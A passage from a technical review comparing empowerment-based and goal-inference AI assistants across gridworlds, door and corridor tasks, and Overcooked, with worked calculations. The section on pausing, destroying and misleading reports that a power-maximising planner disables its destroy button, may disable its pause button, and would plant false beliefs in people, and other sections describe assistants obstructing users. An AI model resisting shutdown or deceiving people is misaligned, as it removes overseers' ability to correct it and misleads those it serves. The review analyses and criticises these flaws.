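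The paper is also frank about how little such bounds imply. Ji, Levine and colleagues describe a choice between a place with two reliable exits and a place with three less reliable ones. To put numbers on it, let the three exits lead to the intended room 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. Give every room a random value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the user aim for the best room on offer. The results are:

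| | Empowerment | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Two reliable exits | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| Three unreliable exits | 0.66 bits | 0.59 |

An assistant that maximises information would take the user to the two reliable exits, although the user would do slightly better with three. Empowerment and its benefit to the user can differ more when states are continuous. Someone who can set a cup down at any of a million distinguishable points within one millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, but no ordinary purpose depends on which point they choose. The paper proves that in such cases empowerment can grow without limit while its benefit shrinks towards zero. The same can happen with a finite number of states if some of them matter more to the user than others.

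### What information leaves out

Both theorems start from information and try to reach reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work in the other direction. They define goal revelation as the information that an observer could gain about a user's goal by watching what happens, and prove that

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the user's actual actions ≤ empowerment

If a user can reliably reach whatever goal they have, the later quantities in the chain must also be high. The reverse does not follow, because each later quantity can be high even when the one before it is zero.

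Their main example has a user in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. The user has three steps, and their goal is to enter one of the rooms. The assistant can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. With the switches working, the user has eight moves at each step (flip one of seven switches or wait), which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the user can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore blocks the rooms, so the user can't reach any goal.

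Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this result to several methods for assistance, including ESR. The objection seems too strong for ESR, because effective empowerment counts only what the user actually does. If the user keeps trying to enter a blocked room, their actions change nothing and carry 0 bits. With the rooms open, their actions carry 2 bits, so ESR's score would correctly favour leaving the rooms open. But if the user gives up on the rooms and starts flipping switches at random, those actions could carry the full 9 bits over three steps, and ESR would reward the assistant for having blocked the rooms.

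The other example applies more directly to ESR. An interface has one command for each of two goals. It achieves the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the command. The outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about the user's goal. If the commands are swapped, so that each can only produce the other goal or fail, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the user never gets what they want. Mutual information depends on how well outcomes can be told apart, so swapping their labels doesn't change it.

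The example assumes that the user keeps pressing the same keys. A person would probably notice the swap and adapt, after which the interface would work as well as before. Adapting is harder if the swap is complicated or if mistakes have serious consequences. The problem is more serious in shared autonomy than in a shared workspace, because a copilot can replace the user's commands.

A measure has to refer to goals to tell a working interface from a swapped one. The floor in the chain does so, but calculating it requires a list of candidate goals and a model of how the user would pursue each one, both of which ESR was designed to do without. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor from interaction logs. It compares how often users achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve a goal by chance, so someone has to label the logs with each user's goal. They recommend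 it only for monitoring, because training an assistant on it would corrupt the measurement.

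## Moving blocks out of a trapped user's way

The most direct comparison of empowerment with goal inference uses a small grid where a user needs blocks moved. Du and colleagues built the grid to show where inference can fail, and their empowerment-based assistant, AvE, got the user to the goal in every trial. Four years later, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* added more blocks, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

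### The task and the results

The user is a program that always tries to move closer to a goal cell. The blocks are too heavy for the user to move, but the assistant can move one into any free neighbouring cell. The assistant observes where the user and the blocks are, but not where the goal is.

Du and colleagues highlight two starting arrangements in which the user cannot move, since that is when help matters most. In one, the user starts in a corner, closed in by two blocks. In the other, it starts at the centre with a block on each of its four sides. They chose these positions because, without blocks, a user has the least empowerment in a corner and the most at the centre. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the user had not reached its goal after 1,000 steps.

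Du and colleagues varied the goal-inference assistant's list of candidate goals. The list contained two cells including the true goal, two cells without it, or every cell on the grid. The empowerment assistant used no list and scored positions by counting end states.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidates including the goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
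| Inference, two candidates, goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

Inference with a short, correct list of possible goals worked best. It never failed, and a user starting from the centre reached its goal in little more than half the time it needed with the empowerment assistant. When the list was too long or lacked the user's goal, inference failed in up to half the trials. The results don't show which flaw is worse, because with 100 trials each, the differences in success rates (55% versus 50%, and 92% versus 90%) could easily be chance.

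The step counts are misleading on their own because Du and colleagues left failed trials out of the averages. From the centre, inference over every cell has the lowest average, 2.27 steps, but only over the half of the trials in which the user arrived. Trials with distant goals probably failed more often. Counting each failure as 1,000 steps, the time limit, would raise the average to about 501, compared with 4.8 for empowerment. The higher figure mostly reflects that arbitrary limit, but it shows how much excluding the failures matters.

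On a five-by-five grid, a size that Myers and colleagues later used, the shortest route to a random other cell averages 2.5 steps from the centre and 4.17 from a corner. If Du and colleagues' grid was the same size, the user took barely longer than this when the assistant inferred the goal from the correct short list. The same was true with their oracle, an assistant that knew the goal. With its help, the user took 4.1 steps from the corner.

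The empowerment assistant was slower because it had no reason to open one side before another. Suppose it clears one side per step in random order, and the user leaves only through a side that brings it closer to the goal. From the centre of a five-by-five grid, a third of the possible goals are in the user's row or column, so only one side will do, and the assistant takes 2.5 steps on average to open it. For the other goals, two sides will do and the average is 1.67 steps. Overall, the user waits about one step longer than if the assistant knew the goal. From a corner, where there are only two sides, the delay is less than a fifth of a step. The actual gaps between empowerment and the best inference were larger, at 2.2 steps from the centre and 0.9 from the corner, presumably because a block that no longer touches the user can still be in its way. But the calculation explains why the empowerment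 assistant lost more time when the user started in the centre.

### How goal inference got stuck

Du and colleagues traced the failures of inference to a deadlock:

1. The assistant has the wrong idea of the goal, or is unsure about it, and moves a block onto the true goal.
2. The user walks up to the block. No further step would bring it closer, so it waits there.
3. The assistant learns about the goal only from what the user does. A user who stands still provides no new evidence, so the probabilities stay as they were.
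4. With the same probabilities and the same grid in front of it, the assistant leaves the block where it is, and the trial runs until the time limit.

Both kinds of bad list make the first step likely. If the list contains two cells and neither is the goal, the assistant has no reason to keep blocks off any other cell, including the goal. If it contains every cell, any block the assistant places will cover a possible goal.

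The deadlock may also explain why inference failed so much more often from the centre, where four blocks could end up on the goal, compared with two in the other arrangement. In both arrangements, the user could not hint at its goal by taking a step until the assistant had moved something, but from the centre the assistant had more directions to guess between.

On the project's web page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues explain that AvE avoids this failure because blocking the user would reduce their empowerment, but this is only part of the explanation. If the user can reach 20 cells, covering any one of them lowers a count of reachable cells, expressed in bits, from 4.32 to 4.25. The assistant therefore has no more reason to keep blocks off the goal than off any other cell at the same distance, and it may well cover the goal while clearing space around the user.

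As before, the user walks up to the covered goal and waits, but now the block is right beside the user and takes away one of its moves. Over a horizon of one step, a block on one side reduces the user's empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2. The assistant can raise the user's empowerment by moving the block away, without working out why the user stopped, and the user then steps onto the goal.

Du and colleagues noted that the inferring assistant could also benefit by switching to empowerment whenever the user was stuck beside a block, and they proposed such hybrids as future work. On this grid, a hybrid would probably combine the speed of inference with the reliability of empowerment, because a user who stops short of the goal always needs a block moved. Outside the grid, people also stop to rest or think, so it would be harder to tell when to switch.

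The variance proxy, AvE's faster substitute for empowerment, did not avoid the problem completely. When Du and colleagues repeated the grid experiments with this proxy instead of the count, the success rate fell by 1%, and the assistant occasionally blocked the goal, as the inferring assistant had. A plausible reason is that variance measures how far apart the end points are, so it can rise when a block covers a cell in the middle of them. Suppose a user is equally likely to end up in any cell of a three-by-three square. The summed variance of the horizontal and vertical positions is 1.33. If a block covers the middle cell and the other eight stay equally likely, the variance rises to 1.5, although the user has lost an option. A count would fall from 3.17 bits to 3.

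### Whether inference had a fair chance

The comparison is less informative if the inferring assistant was weak, and there are reasons to think a better one would have escaped the deadlock. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked exactly how the assistant updated its probabilities. The paper describes the method in a single clause, though Du and colleagues also published their code.

The weak point is the third step of the deadlock, because standing still should be strong evidence of what the user wants. A user who wanted a cell it could reach would be walking there, so one who waits beside a block probably wants what is under it. Suppose the assistant starts with 20 equally likely goals, one under the block and 19 within reach. It assumes that a user whose goal is under the block always waits, and that a user with any other goal pauses by mistake 10% of the time. The probability that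 the goal is under the block then rises from 5% to 34% after one step of waiting, 84% after two, and 98% after three. An assistant with this model of the user would move the block within a few steps.

This remedy works only if the true goal is on the list, because evidence can't raise the probability of a goal that isn't. But if the true goal is missing, waiting would be unlikely under every listed goal, and a designer could use that as a warning that the list is wrong. The failures when every cell was a candidate therefore seem to be a fault of this particular assistant, while the failures when the true goal was missing are closer to a real weakness of goal inference.

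*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) also compares two rules for how an assistant acts when it is unsure of the goal. The first takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the candidate goals. The second picks a goal at random, with likelier goals picked more often, and acts as if it were correct. The assistant acts more confidently under the first rule when uncertainty is high. But in the one problem of its kind where the inferences were inaccurate, the first rule failed, while the second sometimes helped because the assistant's guesses varied.

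Random guessing would help in the block-moving deadlock too. If the assistant gave the covered goal a probability of 4% and picked a new goal at every step, it would pick the right one within 100 steps about 98% of the time, and could then uncover it. An assistant that minimises expected cost could stay stuck for the full 1,000 steps, because every other place for the block might cover a cell it considers more likely to be the goal.

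The user in these trials also did unusually little to help the assistant. A person whose assistant had just dropped a block on their destination would probably push at it, point or complain. How much the deadlock counts against inference depends on how long it takes to escape. If a failed trial from the centre start took 20 steps in total instead of 1,000, inference with two candidates would be quicker on average than empowerment as long as the list missed the goal less than about 27% of the time. At 1,000 steps per failure, the list could miss the goal only about once in 200 trials for inference to remain quicker. Empowerment is attractive mainly where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, which is also how Du and colleagues describe its use.

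### Adding more blocks

Myers and colleagues used the grid to test ESR. They describe the original task as having two blocks, which matches the corner start, and added versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks. On a five-by-five grid, ten blocks fill 40% of the cells. They ran each experiment with 20 random seeds. They plotted the reward the user earned over training, which can't be converted into Du and colleagues' success rates.

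ESR was compared with four main alternatives: AvE, an assistant that acts at random, reward inference (which works out a reward function from the user's behaviour), and the goal-inference assistant from Du and colleagues' study. The goal-inference assistant had the advantage of a world model, so it could predict how actions would change the grid.

| Blocks | Top of the plotted reward scale | Training steps shown | ESR compared with AvE |
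|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30 | 250,000 | Similar final reward, but ESR learned more slowly |
| 5 | about 20 | 400,000 | ESR higher, AvE below random |
| 7 | about 20 | 600,000 | ESR higher, AvE below random |
| 10 | about 10 | 1.5 million | ESR higher, AvE below random |

The scales give only a rough idea of the rewards, but even the best assistant seems to have earned the user much less on the crowded grids. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on every version except the one with two blocks.

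ESR started slowly with two blocks because it has to learn from experience which futures follow from the user's actions before its reward is useful, while AvE has a simulator and can calculate a usable score from the first step. In a training run with five blocks, the estimated mutual information soon became positive and stayed positive, which indicates that the networks had detected some influence of the user's actions on later states. With two blocks, this learning gave ESR no advantage in the end.

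AvE's failure in the later study is harder to explain. It succeeded in all 100 trials from Du and colleagues' centre start, which had four blocks, but did worse than chance in the later study, which had five. One extra block seems unlikely to account for this. Random futures tend to miss a narrow way out, which could make AvE's score noisy or uninformative, but an assistant with such a score should do about as well as a random one. An assistant that does worse must be doing something systematically unhelpful.

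One possible explanation is that the assistant settles on an arrangement of blocks that scores well and stops moving them, even if the goal is underneath or behind one. A random assistant never settles, so none of its mistakes last long. Another is that the two studies tested different versions of AvE. Du and colleagues' main grid results come from counting end states, whereas Myers and colleagues describe AvE as measuring the variance of end states. Variance rewards freeing a completely trapped user relatively little, and it can reward placing a block in the middle of the user's range. If Myers and colleagues ran the variance version, their result is stronger evidence against that proxy than against counting end states.

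The later study is therefore good evidence that ESR works better on crowded grids than the version of AvE that Myers and colleagues trained. It is weaker evidence about why ESR works better, because the two assistants differed both in what they measured and in how they estimated it. On a crowded grid, where the assistant can't clear everything, ESR could have a large advantage because it focuses on the states this user tends to reach, even if both assistants' estimates were perfect.

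### What a trapped user can show

A user with blocks on every side can't reach any goal, so removing a block is the right first move whatever the user wants. This makes the grid a favourable test for empowerment. Another reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper similarly observed that in both the grid and the lander, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. The reviewer asked for more challenging environments with hazards or obstacles. The conference's overall assessment recommended acceptance but listed the "simplistic domains" among the paper's limitations.

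The grid has no dangerous cells and no doors that someone might want to keep shut. The user never has to give up options to reach its goal, as it would if the goal were at the end of a narrow tunnel. There is also nobody else the blocks could obstruct, unlike in the block-moving tests with a bystander that Yang and colleagues designed later.

The greedy user also makes the assistant's help look more valuable than it might otherwise. A strictly greedy user stops if a single block is directly between it and the goal, even on open floor. A slightly more capable user that planned its route could walk around the block, so it would not need help in some of the situations where the assistant steps in.

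Success within 1,000 steps is also an easy standard. An assistant that picked one of the four blocks at random at each step and moved it to a free neighbouring cell would almost certainly score close to 100% from the centre, above two of the three versions of goal inference. If a block were on the goal and the user were waiting beside it, the chance of this assistant leaving that block alone for 20 steps in a row would be 0.3%. The 100% for empowerment therefore mainly shows that it doesn't get stuck. The step count is better evidence that it does something useful, since 4.8 steps is probably much faster than random moves would achieve. However, Du and colleagues' results do not include a random assistant for comparison.

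A fixed rule would have been an even more useful comparison. An assistant programmed to move away any block that touches the user needs no simulated futures, information theory or training. It would free the user from either starting position and uncover a goal as soon as the user stopped beside it. If it matched AvE's 4.8 steps, the two-block and four-block results would show only that clearing space around the user helps. The crowded grids are a better test of whether measuring empowerment adds a benefit, because moving one block there often obstructs something else, and the assistant has to choose which spaces to open.

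## Doors, keys and dead ends

In the block-moving grid, the user always needed help at the start, and no goal lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* tested assistants in two small gridworlds. In the door task, a door separates the user from its goal, and only the assistant can hold it open. The dead-end task reverses both conditions of the block-moving grid. The user can reach its goal unaided, but the goal lies in a corridor one cell wide, which the assistant can block by standing in it. An assistant that did nothing would fail the door task and pass the dead-end task, so a useful assistant has to pass both.

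The assistant's reward was the user's choice, roughly the number of places where the user could be after a set number of steps. With a high discount factor, the assistant opened the door and kept clear of the corridor when the horizon was long, but stood in the corridor and blocked the user from the goal when the horizon was short. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran each setting ten times and got the same outcome every time.

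### Why blocking pays

Within three moves, a user on open floor can reach 25 cells, which is 4.64 bits of empowerment. A user at the end of a one-cell-wide corridor can reach only four, their current cell and the next three, which is 2 bits. If the user's goal is at the end of the corridor, the assistant's reward falls when the user gets there. An assistant that looks three steps ahead can avoid that drop by keeping the user out of the corridor.

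A longer horizon changes the result because the user can walk back out of the corridor. Suppose a corridor of four cells leads off the middle of one side of a five-by-five room. Either the user settles at the far end of the corridor, or the assistant stands in the corridor's first cell and the user waits in the room beside it. Ignoring the cell that the assistant takes up when it is elsewhere, the user can reach:

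| Horizon | User at the end of the corridor | User barred from the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4 cells (2 bits) | 14 cells (3.81 bits) |
| 6 steps | 13 cells (3.70 bits) | 25 cells (4.64 bits) |
| 9 steps | 27 cells (4.75 bits) | 25 cells (4.64 bits) |
| 12 steps | 29 cells (4.86 bits) | 25 cells (4.64 bits) |

Blocking gives the higher score at every horizon up to eight steps. From nine steps on, the user at the end of the corridor can reach nearly the whole room as well as the corridor, so blocking only removes cells from the user's reach. Leaving the corridor open then scores higher, but only by 0.21 bits at 12 steps, compared with a 1.81-bit advantage for blocking at three steps.

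The horizon needed depends on the map. In an 11 by 11 room, blocking would score higher for horizons of up to 17 steps. An assistant that was helpful when tested in a small room could therefore become obstructive in a larger one, even with the same program.

The discount factor, by contrast, determines whether the assistant acts now to avoid a low score later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss five steps away still counts for 59% of its size, so it can be worth walking to the corridor before the user gets there. With a discount factor of 0.1, the same loss counts for a thousandth of one percent, so the assistant would have little reason to go and block a corridor, but also little reason to cross the room and open a door.

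### AvE in the same gridworlds

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested AvE at horizons from 1 to 12 steps. AvE estimates the user's options from random simulated futures. It opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so it passed both tests only at a horizon of 2.

AvE's tendency to miss narrow routes may explain why longer horizons did not stop it from blocking. Random futures also stay close to the starting cell. A user who presses the five keys at random on open floor typically ends up only about three cells away after 12 steps. Lengthening the horizon therefore adds fewer distant cells to AvE's estimate than to a full count of the cells within reach.

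AvE's good behavior at a horizon of 2 is harder to explain. In the example above, a user at the end of the corridor can reach three cells in two steps and a barred user can reach nine, so AvE should still have received more reward for blocking. Its success may depend on details of the map or the training, and is weak evidence that a horizon of 2 would work elsewhere. The choice-based assistant also needed the right settings, but there is at least a reason to expect a long horizon to help it.

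### Foraging and tag

Franzmeyer and colleagues then used two more complex games. In level-based foraging, two agents move around a grid and can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The researchers first trained two agents together, with a shared reward for collecting apples. They then kept one as the user and replaced the other with an untrained assistant. The assistant's reward was the user's immediate choice, a measure of how unpredictable the user's next action is. In the tag game, pursuers chase the user around a continuous space, and the assistant can help by protecting the user.

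The choice-based assistants performed about as well as assistants trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better. This result is stronger than the one in the door task because helping here requires the assistant to coordinate with a moving partner or opponent.

Making a user's next action less predictable helps it collect apples, plausibly because a user who needs a partner has only one sensible option, waiting beside the apple. If it waits 95% of the time and takes each of five other actions 1% of the time, its immediate choice (the entropy of its next action) is 0.40 bits. Once the assistant has helped it collect the apple, the user may have two equally good apples to walk towards, which gives 1 bit. A user with a pursuer close behind has one good direction to run in, and more once the pursuer is out of the way.

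This explanation assumes that the user is already competent. The user's policy came from training on the task, so how certain it is at each moment reflects its goal and what it knows about reaching it. A beginner with no idea what to do would have a high immediate choice from the start, so the assistant would gain little by helping. The assistant did not need to be told the user's goal, but it did learn from a user who acted in pursuit of one.

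### Scoring the ability to reach many goals

The dead-end result suggests scoring what the user can achieve, as opposed to how many places are nearby. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a planner that does this. It has no information about what the user wants at the moment, and it doesn't try to find out. Instead it works through a list of goals that someone might have:

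1. For each goal g, it estimates V(g), the probability that the user would reach g if they wanted to. The estimate allows for mistakes and habits.
2. It combines these probabilities into a single measure of the user's power, W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, where the sum runs over all the goals.
3. If there are several people, it combines their scores in a way that gives the most weight to those with the least power.
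4. It adds up the combined scores over time, with a discount factor, and favours actions that lead to higher totals.

The exponent ζ (zeta) gives more weight to goals the user can reach reliably. With ζ = 2, a user who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. A user who has a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, although the expected number of reachable goals is the same.

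In the last step, the planner chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They chose it partly because their measure will probably leave out some aspects of power, and an assistant that pushed the measure as high as possible could damage those aspects.

When there are several people, the planner adds up 1/2^W for each of them and tries to keep the total low. Two people with 1 bit each give a total of ½ + ½ = 1. If the assistant took away one person's last choice, that person alone would contribute 1, so no gain to the other could make up for it. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that an assistant serving only one person can reduce someone else's power, a problem this rule addresses.

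The protection is weaker in a larger group. Three people with 1 bit each give a total of 1.5. Taking away one person's last choice and making the other two extremely powerful lowers the total to just over 1, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove a general version of this rule in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. If the designer squares each term before adding, no gain to three other people who have 1 bit each can compensate for the loss, but a large enough gain to four can.

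The 2026 version also discounts each goal by the time it takes to reach, which replaces the sharp cut-off of a horizon with a gradual one. Suppose every cell in the corridor example is a possible goal and the user makes no mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.99 for the user's goals, the user has 4.67 bits at the end of the corridor and 4.55 bits if barred from it, so there is no reward for blocking. With a discount factor of 0.5, the figures are 0.42 and 1.11 bits, so blocking is rewarded again. Scoring goals does not by itself solve the dead-end problem, because the designer still has to choose how heavily to discount distant goals.

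### The key and the locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 planner in one small gridworld. The user's actual goal is to reach a green square behind a locked door. The user cannot open the door, but the assistant can fetch a key and unlock it. The assistant's list of possible goals contains every open cell and does not single out the green square.

In the first of two training phases, the program learned how a user would behave for each possible goal. It gave the simulated user extra reward for getting closer to a goal, which speeds up learning. In the second phase, the assistant learned by trial and error to increase the user's power, with ζ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.99 for both the user and the assistant.

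Heitzig and Potham trained the assistant five times from different random starting points. Each time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The last step matters most for comparison with the dead-end task, since an assistant that stayed in the doorway would still have blocked the user. Fetching the key is also a good test of planning, because it doesn't help the user until several steps later.

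Five successes out of five show that the method can learn this sequence reliably on this map, but not that scoring goals works better than counting cells. When every cell is a goal and a user can reliably reach k of them, the planner's measure is log₂ k, the same as a count of reachable cells gives. An ordinary choice-based assistant with a long enough horizon might also have fetched the key. Heitzig and Potham reported no comparison with any other assistant.

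The map also gives the assistant few ways to go wrong. Opening the door can only add to what the user can do, and the discount factor of 0.99 is high enough for the assistant to take the whole sequence of steps into account. A harder test would repeat the experiment with lower discount factors, or put the user's goal in a dead end where the assistant has some reason to stand. The 2026 successor has no gridworld runs. Its only numerical work is solving the equations for simple examples, and Heitzig and Potham leave testing to a planned companion paper.

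### Behaviour derived on paper

Most of the two papers' claims about these planners come from working out which action scores highest in an invented situation. These results show what the objective rewards, assuming the assistant has a correct model of the world and the people in it. No one has yet observed a trained assistant behaving in these ways.

One example has an assistant that can do task A or task B for a user with two buttons. It can label the buttons and commit to obeying them, leave them unlabelled, or do one of the tasks without waiting. With ζ = 2, the scores are:

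- **Labelled buttons.** If the user presses the right one 90% of the time, their power is log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits.
- **Acting without waiting.** The user gets one of the two outcomes for certain and has 0 bits.
- **Unlabelled buttons.** The user has to guess, so each goal has a 50% chance and their power is −1 bit.

The planner would therefore label the buttons. This is an advantage over measures based only on information, which give the same score to a working interface and one with its commands swapped. But if the user pressed the right button less than about 71% of the time, the planner would score higher by doing one of the tasks without asking.

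In the 2025 version, the planner assumes that people expect the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they included this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. In the 2026 version, they drop it and instead prove that committing is at least as good as not committing for a perfectly rational user who thinks the assistant might do anything it has not ruled out.

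An assistant that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as it could, but Heitzig and Potham's planner stops at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the user picks the option they want. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six options.

Heitzig and Potham present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but six options may still be too many. The same user would choose correctly 88% of the time from a menu of two, but only 60% from a menu of six. The planner offers six because the extra goals outweigh the extra mistakes. At ζ = 2, any reasonably competent user would pick the wrong option from their best menu nearly half the time. Raising the exponent to 5 would bring the success rate to about 80%.

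The planner would also ask for confirmation before carrying out some commands. With a user who presses the wrong button 10% of the time and a discount factor of 0.99, it asks twice before acting in the 2025 analysis and once in the 2026 analysis. The results differ because only the 2026 analysis penalizes the delay from the first round of questions. An objective that depends on such details could be hard to tune for real people, whose patience and error rates vary.

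### Pausing, destroying and misleading

Heitzig and Potham also asked whether an assistant would let people switch it off. In their example, the assistant can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. An enabled button gives the user another option, but pressing it means losing the assistant's help. For most settings, the assistant leaves the pause button enabled but disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently.

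The planner does not always leave the pause button enabled. Heitzig and Potham solved the 2026 version for a user who can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the assistant's help and 90 without it. In that case, the planner keeps the button enabled only if it predicts that the user will press it less than about one time in 11. By the same equations, if pausing cut the user's power from 100 to 50, the limit would be about one time in 100. The more useful the assistant is, according to its own model, the more readily it disables the button.

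This seems a serious weakness in an objective meant to keep people in control. Someone who often wants to pause an assistant may have good reason to, and the assistant may be wrong about how useful it is. Heitzig and Potham list refusing to be paused among the possible side effects, though they are unsure whether it is undesirable when the assistant refuses only because doing so increases measured human power.

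The planner can also gain by misleading people. The 2025 paper describes two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance. Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. An assistant that can influence their beliefs would make both expect defection, so that both cooperate. They would be better off by the planner's measure, but only because each had a false belief about the other. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe and what others are likely to do.

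The objective also discourages the assistant from giving people dangerous options. In one case, the assistant can hand over a pill that would put the user in a permanent coma. If the user can otherwise reach about 100 goals and the assistant uses a discount factor of 0.99, it hands over the pill only if the user's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. A simple count of options would favour handing it over, since the pill adds an option until the user takes it.

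All these results depend on giving every goal on the list equal weight, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the score if it divides some kinds of goal more finely than others. They suggest a middle course between empowerment and goal inference, in which the assistant starts with equal weights and adjusts them as it learns what the user wants. This could help in a dead end. In the corridor example with a discount factor of 0.5, where blocking would otherwise lead to a higher score, giving the cell at the end of the corridor twice the weight of every other cell would make the user's score higher there than outside the corridor.

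## Cooking together in Overcooked

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used the cooking game Overcooked as the largest test of ESR, which rewards the assistant when the user's actions reveal more about what happens later. As in the gridworlds, the assistant can both help and obstruct the user. For example, it can hand the user an onion and, within a few steps, stand in front of the pot where the onion has to go. Teams with an ESR assistant outscored teams with a random one in all three kitchens, while the two other trained assistants did far worse than random in one of them. However, the user was a program that imitates recorded players, and later studies give reason to doubt how well such scores predict results with real people.

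### The game and the cloned user

The version of Overcooked that researchers use puts two cooks in a small grid kitchen. To make and serve a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate, fill it and carry it to a serving hatch. Each soup served normally earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move one cell, stay put, or pick up or put down an object. A cook can hold only one object, and two cooks can't stand in the same cell. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) points out that teams lose time when they duplicate work, for example by both fetching a plate when only one soup is cooking, or when they bump into each other.

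The results cover three standard kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, a wall containing two pots separates the cooks, so they share the pots but can't collide. Coordination Ring is a corridor one cell wide around a central counter, so cooks walking in opposite directions meet head-on. Cramped Room has six floor cells and one pot. In all three, either cook could make soup alone.

In the software Myers and colleagues used, the input is a map of the kitchen with 26 layers. They describe the game as "image-based", though the input contains no camera pictures. According to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), the layers mark things like the cooks' positions, the objects and the state of the pots. This input is much larger than that of the block-moving grid, but it has none of the ambiguity of a video of a real kitchen.

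The user was a neural network trained by behavioural cloning to predict what a recorded player did next in each situation. It chose its actions according to those predictions, so it had no goal of its own and made soup only because the recorded players did. Myers and colleagues took the network from earlier work by Laidlaw and Dragan.

Few public recordings exist of people playing the game. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 joint games for Asymmetric Advantages and 16 for each of the other two kitchens. Each game has about 1,200 steps, which gives roughly 20,000 steps per kitchen. These contain many examples of fetching onions but probably few of a partner who behaves strangely.

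### Scores in three kitchens

Myers and colleagues compared ESR with AvE, with an assistant that acts at random, and with one that infers the user's reward using IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn uses the user's behaviour to estimate how much future reward the user seems to expect from each action. It then infers a reward function that would explain those expectations, and the assistant pursues that reward.

| Kitchen | Random | AvE | Reward inference | ESR | ESR's gain over random |
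|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 59.36 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 12.64 (21%) |
| Coordination Ring | 6.02 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 2.38 (40%) |
| Cramped Room | 69.26 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 22.07 (32%) |

If the scores count only served soups at 20 points each, ESR added about one soup per game in Cramped Room and two soups every three games in Asymmetric Advantages. Its largest percentage gain was in Coordination Ring, where it added one soup every eight games and the team still served less than one soup every two games.

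These are low scores for the game. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, pairs of agents trained together to earn points averaged 500 in Asymmetric Advantages, 287 in Coordination Ring and 253 in Cramped Room. ESR's teams earned 14%, 3% and 36% of those averages. The comparison is rough, because both cooks in those pairs were skilled and the games may have differed in length, but it suggests that ESR's teams scored far below what is possible in these kitchens, especially in Coordination Ring.

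### Worse than random

In Cramped Room, the team with AvE served about one soup every four games, while the team with a random assistant served more than three per game. The team with a reward-inference assistant scored over 40% lower than the team with the random assistant. Myers and colleagues say only that AvE did no better than random, which understates how much worse it did.

The map may explain how an assistant could do so much damage. In the standard Cramped Room, a cook can reach the pot from only one of the six cells, the plates from another and the serving hatch from a third. An assistant that stays in any of these three cells and does no work stops the team from serving soup. An assistant that acts at random also gets in the way, but it usually moves away within a few steps.

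AvE's reward may even have encouraged the assistant to stand where it blocked the pot. Suppose AvE scored the variance of the user's position, as it did in the lander task, and the user was equally likely to end up in any of the five cells the assistant left free. The summed variance would be 0.80 with the assistant in a corner and 1.04 with it in the middle column, because the user's possible positions would be further apart. The pot can be reached from only one cell, which is in that middle column.

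Including the pots and onions in the score might not have helped much. AvE estimates the user's options from random key presses, which rarely lead to cooking. A user facing the onions needs at least four correct presses in a row to get one into the pot, and with six possible actions, the chance of pressing those four at random is 1 in 1,296. ESR learns from a user who already cooks, so its estimate can reflect the effect of a free path to the pot.

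This can't be the whole explanation, because the other middle cell leaves the pot free, yet AvE's average was close to zero. The clone may have made things worse. If recorded partners rarely stood still for long, it had few examples of getting around a stationary partner. AvE may also have been poorly tuned for this game.

Reward inference seems to have failed more systematically. Its margin of error was only 0.35 points, so different training runs probably produced much the same unhelpful behaviour. The inferred reward may have favoured whatever the user did most often, such as standing near the onions or the pot. An assistant pursuing that reward would compete with the user for the same few cells.

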